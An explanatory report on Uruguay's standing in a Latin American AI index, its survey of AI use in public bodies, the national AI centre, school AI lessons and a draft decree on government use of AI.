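Uruguay has come third in all four editions of the index. It scored 54.99 in 2023, 64.98 in 2024 and 62.32 in 2025, when Chile had 70.56 and Brazil 67.39, according to Ekos Negocios' *Ecuador se ubica en la mitad baja del ranking regional*. In the fourth edition, launched on 20 October 2026, Uruguay scored 67, against 71.4 for Chile and 68.4 for Brazil, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). Colombia was fourth with 56.8.

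The apparent fall in 2025 came from errors in the 2024 edition, which Soto and colleagues traced to manual work in spreadsheets. The 2024 edition had left participation in scientific conferences out of the research scores and had counted research again under innovation and development. Uruguay received 80.98 for innovation and development, although its two indicators scored only 51.65 and 57.66. The corrected figure is 54.65, which lowers Uruguay's 2024 total to 61.22. Every country lost points, but the top three kept their order, so Uruguay's rank is more reliable than its score.

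The correction also changes Uruguay's rise from 2023 to 2024, which had looked like almost ten points. Part of that rise came from new weights. The 2023 total matches a simple average of the three dimensions, while the 2024 edition used the current weights of 40, 35 and 25%. Applying these weights to the 2023 dimension scores raises the starting point from 54.99 to 56.91. The table shows how each dimension contributed to the change from that starting point.

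| Dimension | 2023 | 2024, first published | 2024, corrected | Effect on total, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | 53.82 | 60.70 | 60.70 | +2.75 |
| Research, development and adoption | 75.95 | 66.68 | 55.95 | −7.00 |
| Governance | 35.19 | 69.43 | 69.43 | +8.56 |
| Total | 54.99 (56.91 on 2024 weights) | 64.98 | 61.22 | +4.31 |

In the figures first published, Uruguay's total rose by 8.1 points, with research, development and adoption subtracting only 3.2. After the correction, the rise is 4.3 points, and the total would have fallen without the gain in governance.

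Even a rise of 4.3 points may be too high, because the weights inside each dimension also changed. With the 2024 weights at every level, the 2023 total becomes 59.1 and the rise shrinks to 2.1 points. But Soto and colleagues corrected only the 2024 edition. If the 2023 calculations contained similar errors, the fall in research, development and adoption is exaggerated and Uruguay improved more than these figures show.

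Some of Uruguay's gain in governance came from changes in what the index counted. Its score for international links rose from 0 to 50, which ILIA's *Uruguay*, the country sheet for 2024, attributes partly to the inclusion and checking of international agreements. That rise added 2.5 points to the total. The sheet also attributes the rise in regulation, from 50 to 73.10, to new indicators.

The corrected total rose by another 1.1 points in 2025. Governance and enabling factors improved again, while research, development and adoption fell to 48.48. Soto and colleagues warn that the two editions are not directly comparable, because they revised several indicators. The same caution applies to the rise to 67 in 2026, when the index added measures, including the affordability of paid generative AI tools.

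### What the governance score rewards

A written strategy counts for far more in the index than a law on AI. The AI strategy indicator makes up half of "strategy and institutions", which is half of governance, which is a quarter of the total. A country can therefore gain up to 6.25 points from its strategy, but at most 0.75 from the indicator for AI regulation.

In 2025, Uruguay scored 89.81 for its strategy, the second-highest result in the region, and zero for AI regulation, down from 100 in 2024. Uruguay had no general AI law in either year, so the drop probably reflects new criteria. It barely affected Uruguay's total because the regulation indicator has a low weight.

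The strategy's score also depends partly on promises. Soto and colleagues credit Uruguay with a phased timetable and "solid" evaluation mechanisms, including public reports, audits and indicators. But the strategy left its deadlines and indicators to the implementation plan, which is not known to have been published. The researchers also place the budget at an intermediate level, though they note elsewhere in the sheet that the strategy specifies none.

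About 85% of the countries in the index's 2026 edition now have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for theirs, according to TeleSemana. *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) reports the index's warning that strategies are advancing faster than their funding. As more countries adopt strategies, having one will distinguish a country less from its neighbours.

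A high governance score is good evidence that a government has written a broad policy and joined the relevant international bodies, but it does not show that a ministry tests its algorithms or that a person refused a loan by a computer can get a human to reconsider.

The index is more informative where it measures things other than government documents. In 2025, Uruguay had 201 software developers per million people, the highest figure in the region, and ranked second for computing capacity. But only 14.5% of its graduates had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which put it 14th. A government could use that result to decide which training to fund.

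Uruguay came 13th for industry in 2025, but that indicator relied on measures such as high-tech employment and manufacturing, which are weak indicators of whether a bank or a farm uses AI. *Uruguay integra el grupo de países pioneros en IA* (Barrios, 2026) reports that Uruguay led the region in AI adoption among firms in 2026. It came first in all three size categories, according to TeleSemana. The two results measure different things, so they do not show that Uruguayan companies transformed themselves within a year.

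The public sector result is the most awkward for Agesic. In 2025 Uruguay scored 97.5 for digital government but ranked only 12th for government adoption overall, because the compilers found no clear evidence of AI in public processes. Uruguay had approved a strategy for using AI in government five years earlier. Agesic's observatory had begun to collect examples from public bodies by 2025, so incomplete evidence may explain part of the gap.

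## AI in government and schools, and the draft decree

The 2025 index found no clear evidence of AI in Uruguay's public processes, but the government had already gathered some in a survey of public bodies. Agesic and the UAIP, the regulator for access to public information, ran the survey between December 2023 and May 2024 for the new AI observatory. The government of Yamandú Orsi, who became president in March 2025, has since opened a national AI centre and a laboratory with Microsoft. In November 2026 Agesic was drafting a decree on how the public administration may use AI.

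### The first survey of AI in the state

According to Agesic's *Relevamiento de casos de uso de aplicación de inteligencia artificial*, 22 of the 60 bodies that received the questionnaire replied. Thirteen of those 22 reported a total of 27 AI systems or projects, eight of which were in operation. The other 19 were in development, in testing or abandoned.

| Type of body | Operating | Other cases | Total |
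|---|---|---|---|
| Central administration, including Agesic | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Autonomous bodies and decentralised services | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Non-state public bodies | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Departmental governments | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 19 | 27 |

The state insurer BSE, an autonomous body, had three systems in operation, more than any other institution. Agesic had two. The industry ministry, the fuel company ANCAP and Ceibal, the public programme for technology in education, each had one. Ceibal also had seven other projects, the most of any institution.

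Thirteen cases used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, and ten used language processing. Eight were chatbots or similar tools for dealing with people, seven used generative AI, six processed images and five predicted problems early enough to raise an alert. Many used more than one of these technologies.

A person took part in the final decision in 18 cases, usually with the system's result as one input, and nobody did in the other nine. Agesic's summary does not show which tasks those nine involved. They may be harmless, such as a chatbot that gives out office hours, but a program that refuses a benefit needs a human decision.

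The survey probably missed a good deal of AI use. The Interior Ministry, which runs the police, and BPS, which pays pensions and benefits, are not among the 22 respondents, although their decisions can affect people more than those of most public bodies. Agesic also asked only for projects that addressed an identified problem and belonged to the body's strategic plan, which excludes informal use, such as an official pasting a case file into a commercial chatbot.

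Public bodies' use of AI has probably grown since. 1619 Education's *Tech Anxiety* (2026), a journalism project on AI in the Uruguayan state, describes dozens of public institutions developing or using such systems. In 2024 the environment ministry's directorate for environmental quality reported no AI systems. Two years later the minister, Edgardo Ortuño, announced that the ministry would use AI in its environmental controls, according to MercoPress' *Uruguay to add AI to environmental controls* (2026). The government had recently raised environmental fines, so a false alarm from such a system could be expensive for a company unless an inspector checks it first.

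### The observatory and its transparency guide

Agesic publishes the reported cases in the observatory and intended to add new ones periodically. Reporting remains voluntary. Agesic's *Sexto Plan de Acción Nacional de Gobierno Abierto*, the country's sixth open government plan, lists the observatory among the initiatives already carried out.

The 2024 transparency guide sets out what public bodies should report. Agesic uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, which covers software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The guide applies to both the system and the whole setting in which a body uses it. This is sensible because a risk score that officials always follow in effect determines the decision, even if the software only "recommends" one.

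The reporting form covers the problem the system is meant to solve, its stage of development, the AI technology and programming languages, the software licence, the partners who built it, the kinds of training data and the difficulties the body ran into. It has no field for error rates or for whether mistakes affect one group more than others. A reader of the observatory can therefore learn that a ministry uses machine learning on text, but not necessarily how often the results are wrong.

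The guide is more useful on requests for information. A public body that has already published the answer can reply with a link. If it cannot explain how a system works, it should say why. Agesic also advises public bodies to tell staff who use a system, or take part in decisions based on it, what the system is for and to give them access to the documentation.

### The Microsoft laboratory

The AI for Good Lab builds small AI tools for public bodies. The state takes part through LATU, Uruguay's technological laboratory, and Agesic is one of the bodies that receive the lab's projects. By early October 2026, after six months of work, the lab had finished three projects and expected to finish five more that month (Barrios, 2026, *Gobierno uruguayo desarrolla ocho proyectos de inteligencia artificial para mejorar procesos*). The target is 16 projects a year for three years.

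LATU's president, Lucila Arboleya, presented the eight projects as evidence that the lab was on schedule. That is true only if the count includes the five unfinished projects. Even a finished project may be a prototype that no office has adopted, so the number of tools in daily use would be a better measure.

The budget is US$400,000 a year, according to Cardozo in *Uruguay apuesta a la inteligencia artificial para mejorar la eficiencia del Estado*. Each dollar the state invests brings a matching credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. At 16 projects a year, the budget is US$25,000 per project. That could pay for a tool that sorts documents, but not for the far more extensive testing that a system for diagnosing patients would need.

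The first projects include pest detection, document processing and administrative procedures. One of them automates work on tender specifications at the state power company UTE. Software for this kind of work usually follows a sequence like this:

1. The program converts the specification, often a long PDF, into text.
2. A language model picks out the requirements, such as a voltage, a delivery date or a guarantee, and lists them.
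3. The program searches each bid for the passage that answers each requirement.
4. It marks the requirement as met, missing or unclear, with a link to the passage.
5. An employee reads the passages and decides.

The last step matters most if UTE uses the tool to compare bids, because a company could lose a contract over a missed sentence. Agesic's transparency guide cites the scoring of bidders as an example of automated decisions that have caused concern abroad. The risk is smaller if UTE only uses the tool to draft specifications, since staff and bidders can read the result before anyone relies on it.

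### The national AI centre

The National AI Centre, which opened on 7 September 2026, does research. The state is funding it initially with a US$10 million loan from the Inter-American Development Bank over four and a half years, according to la diaria's *Uruguay lanza Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). That is about US$2.2 million a year, more than five times the lab's budget.

Diego Garagorry is the centre's executive director and Matías Di Martino is its scientific director. It is less clear which body they answer to. That matters because the centre is supposed to serve universities, companies and the state, and someone has to decide whose needs come first when they conflict.

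The plan is for companies and public bodies to bring problems to research teams, which will build prototypes and hand over the ones that work. Health, education and farming are among the priority areas. Garagorry's examples were the early detection of autism and the analysis of satellite images. These would need very different safeguards, because a false result about a child can lead to months of worry or a missed diagnosis, while a misread satellite image may send someone to inspect the wrong field.

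The government has turned to UNESCO to train the officials who will use AI, which is not the main job of either institution. In July 2026 a resolution from the Presidencia de Uruguay authorised the Planning and Budget Office to sign an agreement with UNESCO's regional office to train officials from all 19 departments in the responsible use of AI. The 2020 government strategy had promised training only for the central administration, so the agreement would extend training to the rest of the country.

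### AI lessons in Ceibal

Uruguayan schools began teaching some of the ideas behind AI well before the national strategy. In 2017 Ceibal started classes in computational thinking, which teach children to break a problem into steps a computer can follow. Ceibal added AI projects in 2022 and a framework for teaching AI in 2023. In 2024 the programme reached 74% of public-school pupils in grades 4 to 6.

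Each class has two teachers. A technical specialist joins by video link, while the regular teacher, who knows the children, runs the activity with them in the room. This lets a rural school offer the subject without hiring a specialist of its own, and the regular teacher learns along with the pupils.

A machine learning lesson at this age typically starts with a question, such as which bin a piece of rubbish belongs in. The children photograph and label bottles, paper and fruit peel, and a simple program uses the pictures to train a model. The class then tests the model on new objects and looks for mistakes. If every bottle in the training pictures was green, the model may fail on a clear one. The pupils add better examples, train it again and compare the results. They learn from experience that a model depends on the data somebody chose for it, which is also the basis for understanding bias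 in a credit score.

The 74% measures how many children took part, not whether they all did an AI project or understood it. To measure understanding, Ceibal would have to give pupils a new problem, such as a model that works badly for one group, and compare their explanations with those of children who had not taken the classes.

Rules for the AI tools that pupils and teachers use are separate from lessons about AI. The data protection law applies when a classroom tool processes a child's name, voice or homework. But many classroom questions, such as whether a pupil may submit an essay written with a chatbot or a teacher may let a program grade it, have little to do with personal data and are mainly for the education authorities to decide. A presidential decree most directly binds the central administration, which includes neither ANEP, the autonomous public education administration, nor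 Ceibal, a non-state public body.

### What the draft decree contains

On 24 November 2026, Uruguayan media reported that Orsi was going to sign a decree on AI in public administration. No text is known to be public, but the press reports agree on its general direction. It has four main elements:

- **Disclosure.** The state will have to say when it uses AI, according to Caras y Caretas' *El Estado deberá decir cuándo usa inteligencia artificial*.
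- **Risk assessment.** Public bodies will have to assess the risks of their systems, as Telenoche reports.
- **Human supervision.** People will have to supervise the systems.
- **Questions and complaints.** Agesic will open channels for both, according to Magni (2026), in *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial*.

The decree was further from completion than the headlines implied. As of its annual event on 25 November, Agesic was still working on a proposal it planned to send to the executive, according to la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026). No signing had been reported by early December. The 2025 decree on test environments went through the same process and came two years after the law that called for it.

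If Orsi signs the draft decree, disclosure, which Agesic now recommends, will become mandatory. Its usefulness will depend on where the information appears. A list on a ministry's website helps journalists and researchers, but someone who has just lost a benefit needs the information in the letter announcing the decision, along with the main reasons for it and how to complain.

Human supervision is already a principle of the national strategy. The decree could make it binding and settle questions the strategy left open, such as whether a reviewer can overrule the system. The amount of review should depend on the risk assessment. A chatbot that answers questions about bus timetables, for example, does not need a person to approve each reply.

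The complaints channel could fill a gap in Article 16 of the data protection law, which names no authority to hear a challenge to an automated decision. It could also cover problems that involve no personal data. For Agesic to decide complaints and not just receive them, the decree would have to give it a deadline, access to the system's records and a way to make a ministry reconsider the case.

Agesic was running two AI systems in 2024, so it could receive complaints about its own software. The URCDP is part of Agesic and could take only cases that involve personal data. A simple remedy would be to send complaints about Agesic to an outside body, such as the national human rights institution.

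### Which bodies a decree can reach

"Public administration" can mean the ministries alone or almost every public body. The executive can give orders to ministries, but it has less power over autonomous bodies, and departmental governments have their own elected authorities. The 2009 decree on information security bound only the Presidency and the ministries. If the AI decree has the same scope, it would cover seven of the 27 cases in the 2024 survey, and three of the eight systems in operation. BSE's three systems and nearly all the education projects would fall outside it.

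A decree limited to ministries could still cover the police, which is an important advantage because the data protection law exempts databases for public security. The police belong to the Interior Ministry, and the President can require that ministry to assess and disclose its AI systems. A security exception in the decree would remove this advantage. The government could keep operational details secret, such as the location of a camera, and still publish that police use facial recognition and how often it produces false matches.

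Regulating private companies is up to Parliament. Peru and El Salvador have AI laws in force, with quite different aims, but Uruguay is not known to have passed a general AI law as of December 2026. The difference between a law and a decree also matters for public bodies, because a later president could repeal the decree without a vote, while a right to human review set out in law would last until Parliament changed it.

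An international treaty could push Parliament in that direction. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI to countries in and outside Europe. Uruguay had taken part in the negotiations as a non-member. The convention requires its parties to assess the risks of AI systems and give people an effective way to complain when a system seriously affects their rights. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and leaves each country more choice about the rest of the private sector. A government signs to show that it intends to join, but the convention would bind Uruguay only after Parliament approved it and the government ratified it. Uruguay is not known to have ratified it.

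### Regulating before depending

The debate in Uruguay is partly about when to regulate AI. Da Rocha (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, argues for regulating before the country becomes dependent. He starts from the common claim that Uruguay must adopt AI, train workers and help companies to avoid being left behind.

Settling the rules early has a practical advantage. Before a ministry signs a contract, it can insist on audits and on a copy of its data in a format that another supplier can use. If it waits five years, its staff will know only one product, its records will be in that product's format, and a change could interrupt a public service, so the supplier will have much less reason to accept new conditions. Negotiating before signing matters even more for Uruguay because it is a small customer for a global technology company.

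The AI for Good Lab is a mild example. The matching credits make experiments cheaper but pay for Microsoft's cloud. When they run out, a public body will have to pay the full price, move its tool elsewhere or shut it down. Agesic has also tested access to public services through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, according to la diaria. This would be convenient for many people, and it would do little harm as long as every service remained available through a channel the state controls.

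Munyo (2026), by contrast, argues in *El riesgo de frenar la IA* that the last thing Uruguay needs is more obstacles for people who invest there. This is a serious objection to a broad law that requires licences and paperwork from every company, because a local start-up is much less able than Microsoft to afford a compliance department. It is weaker against the draft decree, which concerns the state's own conduct. Clear contract terms might even help small suppliers, because a ministry that can take its data with it when it leaves a large supplier is free to switch to a smaller one.

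Orsi has tried to combine the two positions. At an AI event in New York on 22 September 2026, he said that Uruguay wanted "regulation that protects rights" and proposed the country as a trusted regional hub for developing and testing AI, according to la diaria's *Orsi participó en evento sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). On this view, rules would help attract investors. That is plausible if the rules are clear and stable, but companies cannot yet read the decree, so they will find it hard to judge Uruguay as a place to test their products.

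The government is also trying to reduce dependence by building more at home. The national AI centre is meant to develop Uruguay's own research and skills. In a speech marking his first year in office, Orsi announced two AI data centres for the state telecoms company Antel, according to El Cronista. A local data centre can keep sensitive records under Uruguayan law and give public bodies an alternative to a foreign cloud, but it does not make them independent of foreign chips or models. An open-weight model is one whose files users can download and keep, so a ministry running one on Antel's machines could continue to use it after a dispute with the developer. It could not do so with a closed model rented over the internet, wherever its own data are stored.
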